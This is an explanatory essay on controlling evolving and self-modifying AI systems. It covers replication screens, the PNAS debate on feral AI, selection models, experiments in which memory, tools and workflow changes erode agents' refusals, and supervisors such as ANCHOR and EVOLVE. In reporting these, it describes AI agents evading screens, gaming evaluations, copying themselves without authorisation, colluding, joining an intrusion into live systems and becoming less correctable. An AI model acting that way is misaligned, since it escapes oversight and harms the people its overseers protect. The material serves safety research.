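| 50% | −45% | Never |

A screen that removes 5 per cent of harmful copies more than doubles the time available to notice the problem, but the outcome is the same as with no screen.

The calculation assumes that the harmful variant never gets better at passing the screen. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect it to, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about their paper, any imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that allow escape from it. The stricter the screening, the greater the advantage of evading it. If the screen removes half the harmful copies, a mutant that always passes leaves twice as many surviving copies as the ordinary harmful variant, compared with only 11 per cent more if the screen removes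 10 per cent.

A stricter screen also gives evasion fewer chances to arise. Suppose that in each generation one harmless copy in 10,000 turns into the ordinary harmful variant. If the screen removes 10 per cent of harmful copies, that variant levels off at about 1 per cent of the population. If it removes 50 per cent, the variant levels off at about 0.02 per cent. If a mutant that evades the screen can only descend from the harmful variant, the stricter screen leaves about 45 times fewer agents in which it could appear. The three authors wrote that imperfect containment "is bound to undermine its own efficiency", which is too strong as a general rule. Their claim is most likely to hold when the population is very large and a small change is enough to get past the screen.

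Engineered bacteria meet both conditions. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* explains that the chance of escape depends on the mutation rate and population size, and that a kill switch controlled by a single gene will almost certainly fail somewhere in a population large enough for use in a field. US guidelines cited in *A dual biocontainment system specifically constraining the transfer and escape* recommend an escape rate of at most one in 100 million. At that rate, a trillion bacteria would still include 10,000 escapees. If two switches each fail in one bacterium per million, for unrelated reasons, both would fail in only one per trillion. The company could likewise combine its behaviour test with a robot that runs only controllers carrying the company's digital signature, since a controller that wrongly passes the test would still need a valid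 signature to run.

### Three ways to intervene

The PNAS paper proposes gating replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and reshaping selection. Each changes a different part of the calculation.

Gating replication means requiring human approval before a system deploys or hosts itself. This can make each generation take longer. At one generation a day, the 157 generations in the table take about five months, and at one a month they take 13 years. But if the approval step catches no additional harmful copies, the variant still gains 4.5 per cent per generation.

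Treating variants as genetic material means recording where each one came from and reviewing whatever it passes on, including adapters (small sets of weights added to a model) and merges (which combine the weights of several models). When reviewers find a harmful variant, they can trace and remove its descendants without catching each one separately, which raises *d*. Merges need their own tests, because tests of the parents may not show what the merged model can do. In experiments reported in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026), merged language models outperformed every one of their specialised parents, which is also a reason to want merges.

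Reshaping selection reduces the harmful variant's advantage, for example through routine tests that penalise deception. If the advantage fell from 10 to 4 per cent, removing 5 per cent of harmful copies would be enough to make the variant decline. A screen that misses some harmful copies can work when the advantage is this small, although according to the press release, central human control of AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". That demand makes more sense for a system that can copy itself beyond the reach of any screen.

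Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't apply any of this until they can tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need it. They suggest assessing five properties:

- whether the system can create copies of itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- whether it can vary them, for instance by rewriting or merging
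- whether rewards, markets or survival select among the variants
- whether it can reach the outside world, for instance through browsers, cloud computing or robots

The company's simulated search has heredity, variation and selection, but its controllers can't copy themselves or reach anything outside the simulator. A coding agent with a company credit card and a cloud account might have all five properties. Rana and Singh would require lineage records for high-impact agents and forbid the release of any that could acquire cloud resources on their own or deploy themselves unsupervised.

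### The domestication argument

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that this makes selfish AI likely. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework of "Darwinian spaces", which treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. It places each evolving population along several dimensions, such as how accurately individuals are copied, how smoothly fitness changes from one variant to the next, and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Most computer viruses are only marginally Darwinian because they replicate without mutating.

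In the clearest cases of natural selection, offspring inherit from a few parents and differ from them in small, unplanned ways. AI systems differ from this pattern in all three respects. Developers borrow improvements from unrelated systems, so lines of descent mix. They also make large changes, sometimes starting from scratch, and can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich regard this guidance by intelligent agents as the most important difference.

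They compare it to domestication. A breeder can run a ruthless competition in which only the most docile animals reproduce, and the winners will be docile. Even a harsh market therefore needn't produce selfish AIs, as long as people choose which systems to copy and want obedient ones. But they agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if very capable AIs "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

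The framework shows why Lewontin's three conditions are too weak to predict a system's character, but not that directed evolution is safe. A developer who makes large, planned changes can produce a dangerous system faster than random mutation would, so safety depends entirely on what the developer selects for and can detect.

### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered the domestication argument in their April paper. Farmers breed cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape its breeder. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may close the gap in ability that lets people control it. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replied that developers have selected chess programs for ability for decades without making them harder to control. But chess programs only choose chess moves, while general agents can also write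 code and use networks, which affects whether people can contain them.

The April paper also objected that anyone can copy and modify models whose weights are public, so nobody controls them centrally. Boudry answered that selection by many people is still breeding. Many farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced today's crops and dogs, and such variety may make it less likely that all AIs converge on one selfish type. The three authors added that later users may select for engagement, offensive ability or skill at evading filters, even if the original company selected for docility. Boudry counts this as breeding by people with bad intentions. His distinction matters for predicting whether AIs will acquire drives of their own, but an ethical boundary has to cover deliberately bred violations too, because they harm their victims just as much.

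They also disagreed about current systems. The April paper presented the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry pointed out that its agents reproduce according to their scores on coding tests that people chose, and that none of them reproduces in the wild. He described apparent deception by language models as mostly an imitation of human text, which AI companies train out when they find it. Relying on that training is risky because, as Hochberg's model showed, selection against detected misconduct can favour misconduct that stays hidden.

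Boudry condensed his essay into a PNAS commentary, which appeared in July 2026 with a response. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that even breeding can go wrong, because evaluators of complex systems can judge only outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. They cited experiments in which AI systems replicated without an explicit prompt, or copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Their April paper had said that known agents could not fully replicate themselves, according to the Brighter Side of News summary. Müller and colleagues acknowledged that the newer abilities did not result from evolution, but said that these abilities make an ecosystem possible. They also appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against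 serious or irreversible damage.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responded that precaution also has victims, citing the deaths from air pollution that followed when countries rejected nuclear power. He allowed that a narrower principle might apply to true catastrophes. On outward behaviour, he noted that dog breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. The comparison is less reassuring for software, because a flaw in a popular model is present in every copy at once, whereas a breeder's mistake affects one litter at a time.

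By the end, both sides supported a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, but they still disagreed about how near the danger is and how much damage feral AIs could do. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AIs helping to hunt the feral ones. The experiments on self-copying make the April warning more credible, but evolution would take more than a single escape. Copies would have to survive in the wild, vary and pass on their differences over many generations.

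### Two mathematical models

Two models from 2026 describe how selection might act on AI when people control some of the resources. They differ mainly in what can change.

| | Harris: self-designing AIs | Lo and Zhao: humans and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| How new variants arise | Each AI designs its successors | Copies inherit a tendency to help people or serve themselves |
| What people control | How much computing power each AI's descendants get | Which AIs to restore after a failure |
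| Do people change? | No | Yes, their numbers and willingness to help can rise or fall |
| Left out | Communication between AIs, and designs that adapt to human behaviour | Deliberate reasoning by AIs about human welfare |

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, treats evolution as movement along an endlessly branching tree of programs. The abundance of program *n* in the next generation is

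*yₙ*(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ*(*t*),

where *yₘ* is the abundance of a parent program *m*, *fₘ* is the computing power that people allocate to its descendants, and *Qₙₘ* is the probability that it designs *n*. People choose *f*, but *Q* depends only on how the programs work.

Harris shows that the average fitness of self-designing AIs can fall, because a good program may design bad successors. In biology without mutation, average fitness never falls, and it rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. A program's long-run success depends on how fast its whole line grows, which Harris calls the lineage exponent. For example, suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants 1.5. A's line is larger at first, but B's overtakes it in the third generation. Reviewers deciding whether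 to copy a program would therefore need to test the programs it designs as well as the program itself.

Harris also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. Under these assumptions, fitness converges on the highest value that the search can reach. This is beneficial only if people reward the right traits. If evaluators give a program 8 units of computing power for its real ability and 2 more when it deceives them, the fittest programs are both able and deceptive. This happens even though intelligent agents design every variant, so directed variation alone does not remove the danger.

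Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria instead of human judgment. That would remove the reward for flattering an evaluator, but an objective test can have gaps too, like the one in Poudel and colleagues' memory check. A test of ability is also a poor measure of harm. Harris also finds that if human welfare has no lower limit, catastrophe can occur even when fitness reaches its maximum.

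*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) extends the model of shared risks that Lo, Zhao and Brennan used in *Alignment by Socialization*. In the extended model, an aligned copy uses some of its resources to help people, while a self-directed copy uses everything for replication. Helping people at large gives a lineage no advantage, because its competitors share the benefits. But copies of one model can all fail together, and people may choose to restore the ones that helped them, so alignment works like insurance against a shared failure.

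An example with invented numbers shows how this insurance works. In nine generations out of ten, each self-directed copy leaves two copies and each aligned copy leaves one. In the tenth, a shared fault stops them all, and people restart only the aligned copies, which leave one copy each. A lineage without aligned copies dies out at the first fault, and a lineage of only aligned copies never grows. A lineage grows fastest when 20 per cent of its copies are aligned. If people mistakenly restart one in ten of the self-directed copies, that optimal share falls to 10 per cent, and if they restart more than about 18 per cent, it falls to zero. The optimal share would also fall if self-directed copies could restart themselves.

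Lo and Zhao find similar thresholds in their full model for how accurately people target their help and for how well AIs can restore themselves. They also find that people may stop checking which AIs deserve help, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Even when some alignment persists, it may be too little for humans to survive. In the example above, four out of five copies still serve only themselves.

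Their analysis of control goes beyond the screening table. A penalty for self-directed behaviour must be strong enough to discourage it, but not so strong that systems do better by faking compliance or evading control. If people later remove the restrictions and have no other way to favour aligned systems, alignment gradually disappears. In both models, safety therefore depends on how well people judge what they reward, but neither model uses data to estimate how well they do so.

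### Evolving physical robots

It is easier to control the copying of physical robots than of software, because somebody has to build each robot. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) describes reproduction in two steps. A computer first mutates or recombines the digital specifications of parent robots, and then a workshop builds the offspring. At the time, no 3D printer could make a complete robot with a processor, battery, sensors and motors, so robot arms had to combine printed parts with ready-made components.

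Robots that evolve and reproduce could pose three risks. They might multiply until they use up space, energy or materials. Selecting them for a task might produce harmful methods, such as cutting up car tyres to get rubber. They might also become so much more capable than people that they end up arranging human life, even if benevolently. None of this requires human-level intelligence, since many simple robots working together could do serious damage.

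Their main safeguard is a single centre where all reproduction takes place. The centre can count the robots, limit how many it makes each day, test each one before release, and stop evolution with a kill switch. A daily limit greatly slows population growth. Ten robots that doubled every week would become about 670 million in half a year, whereas a centre that built ten a day would add only 1,820. But the limit doesn't control which robots get built. If the centre gives the most places to the offspring of successful tyre cutters, tyre cutting will spread through the small population as it would through a large one. The kill switch only prevents new robots from being made, so the company would need a separate way to recall those already in homes.

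Eiben and colleagues expect evolving robots to change in ways that weaken such controls. They consider it very unlikely that robots will find a way to reproduce outside the centre, but more realistic that robots will stop sending data about their behaviour. To prevent outside reproduction, they suggest making every robot depend on an ingredient whose supply people control. Biologists similarly engineer bacteria that can't live without a nutrient the laboratory provides. They also suggest a compulsory recorder, like an aircraft's black box, in case robots stop sending data. Designers could also build in a value, such as having no wish to reproduce independently, but mutations might remove it, so the centre would have to check for it in every new robot.

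For software, the nearest equivalent to a workshop is computing power. Harris assumes people control it, but that control can fail. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion did not create an evolving population, but it shows that limits on copying need to be enforced by the machines that could run the copies, not only by the test environment.

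### What gated copying costs

A gate slows the search whenever tests take longer than copying. Suppose the company tests every controller against its dummy hand for an hour and can run 20 tests a day. A round of 100 controllers then takes five days, and 300 rounds take just over four years. If the company tests only the 20 best in each round, the search takes 300 days.

The loss of variety can be more serious, because waiting longer does not restore it. Population geneticists estimate this loss with the Wright–Fisher model, in which each child descends from a randomly chosen parent. With *N* parents, the chance that two individuals carry different versions of a trait falls by 1/*N* of its value each generation, unless mutation or immigration adds new versions. With the company's 20 parents, half of this variety disappears in about 14 rounds. If only five pass the gate, that takes about three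 rounds. Gilestro shows that a simple model of an AI retrained on its parent's output follows the Wright–Fisher process exactly, so the same arithmetic can apply to generations of AI models.

Gilestro also found a remedy, which is to add verified real data in each generation. This works like immigration, and its effect depends on the number of real samples, not on their share of the total. By analogy, the company could admit a few independently developed and tested controllers each round, and would not need more if its population grew.

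These estimates assume that the gate rejects harmless candidates at random. Human reviewers are more likely to reject what they don't understand, and an unfamiliar way of driving may be what the search was meant to find. With a single centre, whatever its test misses will be missed everywhere. Several centres with different tests would preserve more variety, as Boudry's many breeders do, but a harmful variant might then spread through the most lenient one. The centres could avoid this by sharing a strict limit on harm and differing only in what they reward.

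The company can keep most of the speed by running the slow tests only on controllers that are about to be installed in real homes, because a controller is a list of 200 weights that can't do anything until the server runs it. Agents that write and run code may need a check before they are copied even inside the simulator, because an agent could find a way out before the release test.

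## Keeping and revising the boundary in systems that change themselves

A check before copying protects people only if the copy doesn't change afterwards. The company's controllers don't change, because each one is a fixed list of 200 weights. Suppose the next model of the robot also has a language-model agent that plans the cleaning, keeps notes on each home, writes small programs for new jobs and rearranges its own routine. The company may test the agent thoroughly before selling the robot, but after a month in a customer's home it will be a different system from the one the company tested. These changes can remove its ethical limits even if nobody attacks it.

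### Four routes to misevolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents keep their limits as they improve. It examines four parts of an agent that can evolve: the language model, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the sequence of steps the agent follows).

To study changes to the model itself, researchers tested systems that had trained on tasks the systems generated. Every system became less safe. In one kind of self-training, tested every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. Another system, which operates a computer for its user, stopped refusing harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites that it had previously avoided.

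Circuit anchoring is meant to prevent this kind of loss during training, but it would not help with the other three routes, because they don't change the model's weights. In the memory experiment, a coding agent solved software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that had worked. The team then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the notes and 54.4 per cent with them, while the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

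Memory can also mislead an agent about what people want. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the ratings they had earned. In more than 60 per cent of cases, several leading models then chose an action that had scored well before but harmed the user or the business. None did so without the records. When a user had been shot, one medical agent only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers wrote the records, the experiment shows how much damage a misleading memory can do, but not how often an agent would build one for itself.

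In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and was tested on ten requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable request for a refund, received a high rating and started to associate refunds with high ratings. This was one run with few test requests, so the exact round means little, but an inspection at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

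For tools, the team gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack an archive in a harmless task, then reuse it on an archive that someone could have built to overwrite system files. Agents based on eight leading models acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. The team also hid malicious code in public software and offered the software to agents. The most careful of six models rejected only 7.28 per cent of this software.

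An automatic search spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for solving programming problems. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The winning workflow wrote three answers and picked the best, and a detailed answer tends to look better than a refusal, so a step that looked harmless could make refusals rarer. If the workflow refused only when all three answers were refusals, and each answer independently had a 36.3 per cent chance of being one, it would refuse 4.8 per cent of the time, close to the measured 5.6 per cent.

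### How little the repairs restored

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each route. They gave the self-trained model extra safety training. They told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, and they added an instruction about safety to the step that picks the best answer.

| Route | Measure | Before evolution | After evolution | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
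| Model | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The memory and workflow repairs each recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals. Asking agents to check outside software before using it worked better. It raised the most careful model's rejection rate for malicious projects from 7.28 to 69 per cent, but the model still accepted almost a third of them. Most of these repairs were a sentence or two added to a prompt. The results show that a company can't count on a quick fix after the damage has appeared, but they leave open whether stronger repairs would work.

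### Why harmless experience weakens a limit

It is not obvious why notes from ordinary software problems made the coding agent more willing to write harmful code. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* by letting agents built on seven models collect experience only from harmless tasks, on websites and in simulated homes. All seven then carried out more harmful requests. On one browser test, the rate rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

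In cases where an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour, the researchers found that most of the notes involved were instructions for completing tasks. An agent might have a note on how to open something and put an object inside, but not on when to avoid doing so. Agents did harm more often when they retrieved more notes. Because long prompts can also confuse a model, the team replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate of harm was then 38 per cent, compared with 51 per cent with notes it had collected as it worked, so the content of the notes was responsible for the difference. The agents did not recover by themselves, even in runs of more than 800 steps.

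An obvious remedy is to store examples of refusal too. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the rate of harmful actions rose much less, but the agents completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks. Similarly, if the cleaning robot stored a note that it had stayed out of a room because a baby was on the floor, that note might later keep it out of a room with a doll on the floor.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, made the incentive explicit. They trained two copies of a small model to use a coding tool for mathematics. An agent lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. It earned 1.2 points for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore improved the expected score on an easy problem only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points, compared with 10 percentage points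 on a hard problem. The agents saw up to five easy problems, with the results of their choices, and then faced hard ones.

After five easy problems, one trained copy used the tool on only 17.2 per cent of hard problems, down from 57.3 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 59.2 to 45.2 per cent. The other copy also got worse, and both went from being more accurate than the untrained model to less accurate. The agents had learned that they could skip the tool on easy problems, then wrongly applied that lesson to hard ones. The same error would matter ethically if a robot learned in homes without children that it could safely skip a slow check for people, then skipped the check in a home with children.

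Such habits can also spread between agents. In another experiment, eight agents each decided whether to collude, and all could see what the others had done in earlier rounds. If enough agents colluded, each colluder's capital was multiplied by 1.2; if too few did, it was multiplied by 0.8. Agents that stayed out kept what they had, so colluding paid on average if it was more likely than not to succeed. When success required four colluders, training against collusion had cut the rate from 76.8 per cent to 57.1 or 35.7 per cent, depending on the method, but the rate rose again over three rounds as collusion succeeded. When success required six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion nearly stopped.

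Trained behavior does not always break down like this. Han and colleagues trained agents in a bargaining game to push a number up or down according to their role. Over six rounds, those agents rarely broke their roles, while untrained agents did so increasingly often. Self-evolution may also undermine the test of an agent's behavior rather than the behavior itself, as when agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed the evaluation meant to stop them from inventing results.

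### An outside supervisor

If an agent's own experience leads it away from the boundary, an overseer that does not share that experience could correct it. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a supervisor to two methods in which a model trains on tasks it sets for itself. The supervisor is a separate language model that reads the tasks, plans, reasoning and answers, and figures on how many answers passed their tests. It describes errors and risks but does not supply solutions. ANCHOR then summarises the supervisor's comments and adds them to the model's instructions for the next step. The comments don't affect the reward, so deceiving the supervisor does not directly earn the model a higher one.

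The table shows the results for the largest model trained with one method and the smallest model trained with the other. An attack here is a harmful request, and resistance to reward hacking means that memories of past rewards don't lead the model to make bad choices.

| Model and measure | Before self-training | Self-training alone | With ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model: successful attacks | 19.2% | 12.8% | 7.9% |
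| Larger model: resistance to reward hacking | 61.0% | 34.1% | 73.2% |
| Larger model: coding score | 61.2 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| Smaller model: successful attacks | 15.6% | 24.1% | 22.5% |
| Smaller model: mathematics score | 18.8 | 26.5 | 26.0 |

Self-training alone made the larger model harder to attack but much easier to lead into reward hacking, so a company that measured only one of these effects could badly misjudge the change. ANCHOR improved both. A fixed set of safety instructions helped far less, leaving resistance at 43.9 per cent, which suggests that most of ANCHOR's benefit came from its continuing review. The smaller model, however, remained easier to attack than before self-training.

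ANCHOR interfered little with improvement. Across six models, it lowered some coding and mathematics scores by up to 1.8 points and raised others by up to 1.9. Each training step took at most about 16 per cent longer. Shi and colleagues also found that the supervisor gave the best return when it reviewed 30 to 40 per cent of the material. But they calculated that return by averaging coding, mathematics and safety, so it is a poor guide to how many violations a company would miss by reviewing less.

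### Guardrails that evolve

ANCHOR's supervisor stays the same while the agent changes, so it may miss risks that its designers never considered. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system whose protections evolve too. EVOLVE examines a request and the agent's planned actions. If it finds an unfamiliar risk, it writes a small program to check for that risk and combines the program with similar ones from earlier cases. A separate auditing agent inspects each program before the system uses it and sends faulty ones back for repair.

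EVOLVE can also change a plan so that the agent still does something useful. When the team told a real robot arm to move a knife along a path blocked by a wooden cube, EVOLVE changed the plan so that the arm moved the cube out of the way first. A guardrail like this could let the cleaning robot get more done than one that stopped it at every risk.

EVOLVE's F1 scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 across three collections of test cases and four language models. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed dangers. One rival scored 0.83 on one collection and 0.18 on another. When the team gave EVOLVE a fixed list of risks instead of letting it identify new ones, its score fell from 0.91 to 0.64, and nearly half its alarms were false. When it could no longer combine new programs with old ones, its score fell only to 0.89. On that test, recognising new risks helped far more than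 accumulating protections over time.

The guardrails also needed checking, because more than 20 per cent of the programs had security flaws when first written. With one model, half of the programs for household devices did. Auditing cut the share from 44.78 to 8.20 per cent for programming tasks with one model, and from 15.89 to 1.87 per cent for financial tasks with another. The audit used a language model to check for ten known types of software flaw. A program could have none of these flaws and still rest on a poor idea of what counts as harm. The protected agents did not evolve in response to EVOLVE, so it is unclear whether the guardrails would keep up with agents selected for getting past them.

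### Limits on what the system may rewrite

A simpler protection is to put some parts of the system out of the agent's reach. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this to some extent. Its agents rewrite their own code, but Zhang and colleagues fixed the procedures that maintain the archive and choose which agents reproduce. This did not prevent the gaming, because the choice relied on scores and the agents could edit the markers that the scoring depended on. To prevent this, a structural limit has to cover everything the measurement relies on.

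*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains why some parts of a self-changing system need more protection than others. Suppose a coding agent bypasses a permission check once. If it keeps no record, the harm ends there. If it saves the trick as a reusable skill, every later task may use it. If it removes the security checks from its procedure for approving new skills, it may acquire any number of unsafe ones. Gong and colleagues would therefore let the agent propose skills but not alter its security tests or extend its own permissions.

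Such limits rule out some improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, can't discover a better way to choose parents, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. Nobody has measured how much improvement these limits prevent. The loss may be modest, since the research agent that could make only four kinds of edit to its workflow did better than one that could rewrite itself freely.

### Approving and undoing each change

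The company can test each change to the parts an agent is allowed to modify on a separate copy before the change reaches a customer's home. Gong and colleagues add that the system that proposes a change should not also approve it, and that no update should be able to alter or replace the authority that approves updates. A different language model is not necessarily an independent judge, because two models trained on similar data may miss the same problems.

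The boundary can erode gradually even if the company checks every change. Suppose the company accepts an update as long as the new version's refusal rate for harmful requests is at most one percentage point below the last version's. After 45 updates, the rate could fall from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, the same drop as in the memory experiment, without any update failing the test. The company should compare every version with the original as well as with its predecessor, using the same requests and the same judge each time.

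Gong and colleagues also consider it an open problem that changes may be safe separately but unsafe together. For example, one update might let the robot keep a map of each home, and another might let it send its files to the company when it develops a fault. With both updates, a faulty robot would send the company maps of people's bedrooms. The company would have to test combinations of updates, and each new optional update doubles the number of combinations.

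If a bad change gets through, the company can go back to an earlier version. In the customer-service simulation, returning to round 50 would have removed the false lesson about refunds, along with everything useful the agent learned in the next ten rounds. Deleting only the record of that one refund would keep the useful lessons, but the agent might already have drawn general strategies from it. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend lineage records for skills and memories, like those proposed for model variants. Even a complete record only helps to restore the software and can't undo physical harm, such as an injury to a child's hand.

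### When the boundary is wrong

All these methods treat any movement of the boundary as a loss, but the boundary may be mistaken, and a perfect supervisor would then enforce the mistake in every later version. For example, a rule that the robot must stop whenever a person is in the room would be too strict, because the robot would never clean the floor of a woman who can't leave her bed. The 10-newton limit would be too loose if doctors found that 6 newtons can injure people with brittle bones.

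One reason to take this danger seriously is that humans departed from evolution's incentive, which Ecoffet and colleagues count as a gain. In their account, reason evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but people then used it to question whether their desires were worth following. If something had kept our ancestors to evolution's incentive, as much safety research tries to keep an AI to its objective, they could not have acted on their answers.

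The argument works better against tying an agent to its fitness function than against giving it an ethical boundary. A robot that stops looking for dirt is like a person who decides not to have children, but a robot that abandons the force limit is more like a person who decides that hurting others is acceptable. People have used reason to reach both decisions.

Ecoffet and colleagues point out that whether evolved agents would respect people may depend partly on moral realism, the disputed view that some ethical claims are objectively true. If moral realism is right, a search may be more likely to produce agents that reach sound moral judgements by reasoning. But that would not show that a particular agent had reasoned well, and the orthogonality thesis implies that an agent could understand a moral truth and not care about it. They offer few confident recommendations because researchers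 have hardly studied the problem. Their argument is still a good reason to make sure somebody can change the boundary.

### Keeping the system correctable

Changing the written boundary is useless if the system no longer responds to the change. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that an agent that modifies itself could stop responding even while it behaves well. The paper calls an agent teachable if it can still learn from new human guidance, and apply the lesson broadly, after any series of changes it is allowed to make to itself.

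An agent could lose this ability in three ways. It might discard concepts, such as consent, that don't help it score well but that people need to explain what it did wrong. It might respond less to correction. Or it might adopt a rule that rejects changes to itself that would make it easier to correct.

Selection for reward alone can make an agent less responsive to human correction. Suppose the agent learns from both its task reward and correction, and corrections tend to lower its reward. A change that halves the weight it gives to correction then looks like an improvement. After five such changes, the weight is 1/32 of what it was, and a lesson that once took 100 examples may take 3,200. The agent still passes the old tests because it has kept its old behavior. The company might notice the problem only when it lowers the force limit to 6 newtons and the robot keeps pressing with 9.

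Wang and colleagues support the idea with a small experiment on a simple classifier. They stopped training one copy at a set point and gave a second copy 2.4 times as much training. The two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. The same corrective lesson then raised accuracy on new examples by 0.50 percentage points in the first copy and 0.44 in the second. This difference in improvement is small compared with the variation in the results, and neither copy modified itself. The main support for the idea is their argument, along with other researchers' finding that neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn.

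One proposed remedy is to allow a self-modification only if it maintains or improves performance and keeps the agent's correctability at or above a set minimum. These two tests have to run outside the part of the system that the agent can edit, or the agent could remove them. The proposal also reserves some of the agent's capacity to learn for correction alone, so that ordinary training can't use it up.

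Wang and colleagues consider the objection that strict limits on what an agent can do are safer than a promise that people can correct it later. They agree that such limits are often the best immediate protection, but an agent can't learn anything from a limit when the rules change. They also accept the objection that the reserve would reduce performance, and compare it to a car's braking distance, which has a drawback too but lets the driver respond to surprises.

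An agent that readily accepts correction can also be corrupted easily. The customer-service agent was so teachable that one customer with an unreasonable request taught it to give away money. Correctability is therefore valuable only if the system distinguishes the people entitled to correct it from everyone else who gives it feedback.

### Who may change which rules

The company could prevent the robot from changing a rule while still letting people change it. The robot would have no way to alter the force limit, for example, but the company could lower it tomorrow. This would avoid much of the dilemma the company would otherwise face, because a boundary that nobody could change would keep the limits from weakening but preserve any mistakes, while making every rule amendable would allow corrections but also let the limits weaken over time.

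That leaves the choice of people. The company has an interest in loosening any rule that reduces sales, and its customers are often not the ones who get hurt. Gong and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards for changes that could spread further or affect how the system approves later changes. For the robot, the arrangement might look like this:

| What might change | What the agent may do | Who decides |
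|---|---|---|
| Routes, notes and small programs | Make changes on a test copy | The company's automatic tests |
| Noise and knocks against furniture | Propose changes | The company, after asking customers and neighbours |
| Force limit and stopping for people | Report cases where the rule does harm | The company together with an outside safety body |
| Tests, permissions and the procedure for changing rules | Nothing | The outside safety body, after public consultation |

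It would make sense to let the company tighten the force limit immediately but require an outside body to agree before the limit is loosened, because someone could be injured while a tighter limit waits for approval. But a stricter rule can also harm people, including the woman in bed, so the outside body should review emergency restrictions after a few months.

Allowing the agent to report harmful rules keeps part of what Ecoffet and colleagues value, since the agent may notice cases that people have missed. The robot could report that it had skipped the same bedroom 40 times, and people could then examine the evidence without giving the robot authority over the rule. If the agent is right and people are slow to accept it, the harmful rule will stay in place longer than it should. But that mistake is easier to fix than a change made by an agent that reasoned badly and can no longer be corrected.

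A new rule also has to apply to what the system learned under the old one. Notes that recommend a route because it worked when the limit was 10 newtons may be wrong once the limit is 6, so the company should record which rules were in force when the agent wrote each note. Similarly, if the evolutionary search has favoured controllers that press with just under 10 newtons, the new limit may forbid almost all of them. A company that had also kept gentler controllers, even ones that collected less dirt, could start again from those.

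## Testing whether the search is still safe and inventive

Whatever force limit the company chooses, it needs evidence that the search stays within the limit and still finds good new controllers. One run can't provide that. If the winning controller is gentle but collects little dirt, the limit may have hindered the search, or the search may just have been unlucky.

### Running the search with and without the boundary

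The company can tell these apart by running the search in pairs, one run with the boundary and one without, using a new random seed for each pair. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so both runs in a pair can start from the same 100 controllers. The runs without the boundary have to stay in the simulator, because they could hurt people anywhere else.

Both runs should get the same amount of computing rather than the same number of rounds. The bounded search puts its controllers through 500 encounters with virtual people, and the comparison should include this extra computing because the boundary requires it. If the encounters take up a fifth of the bounded search's computing time, the unbounded search can try 25 per cent more controllers.

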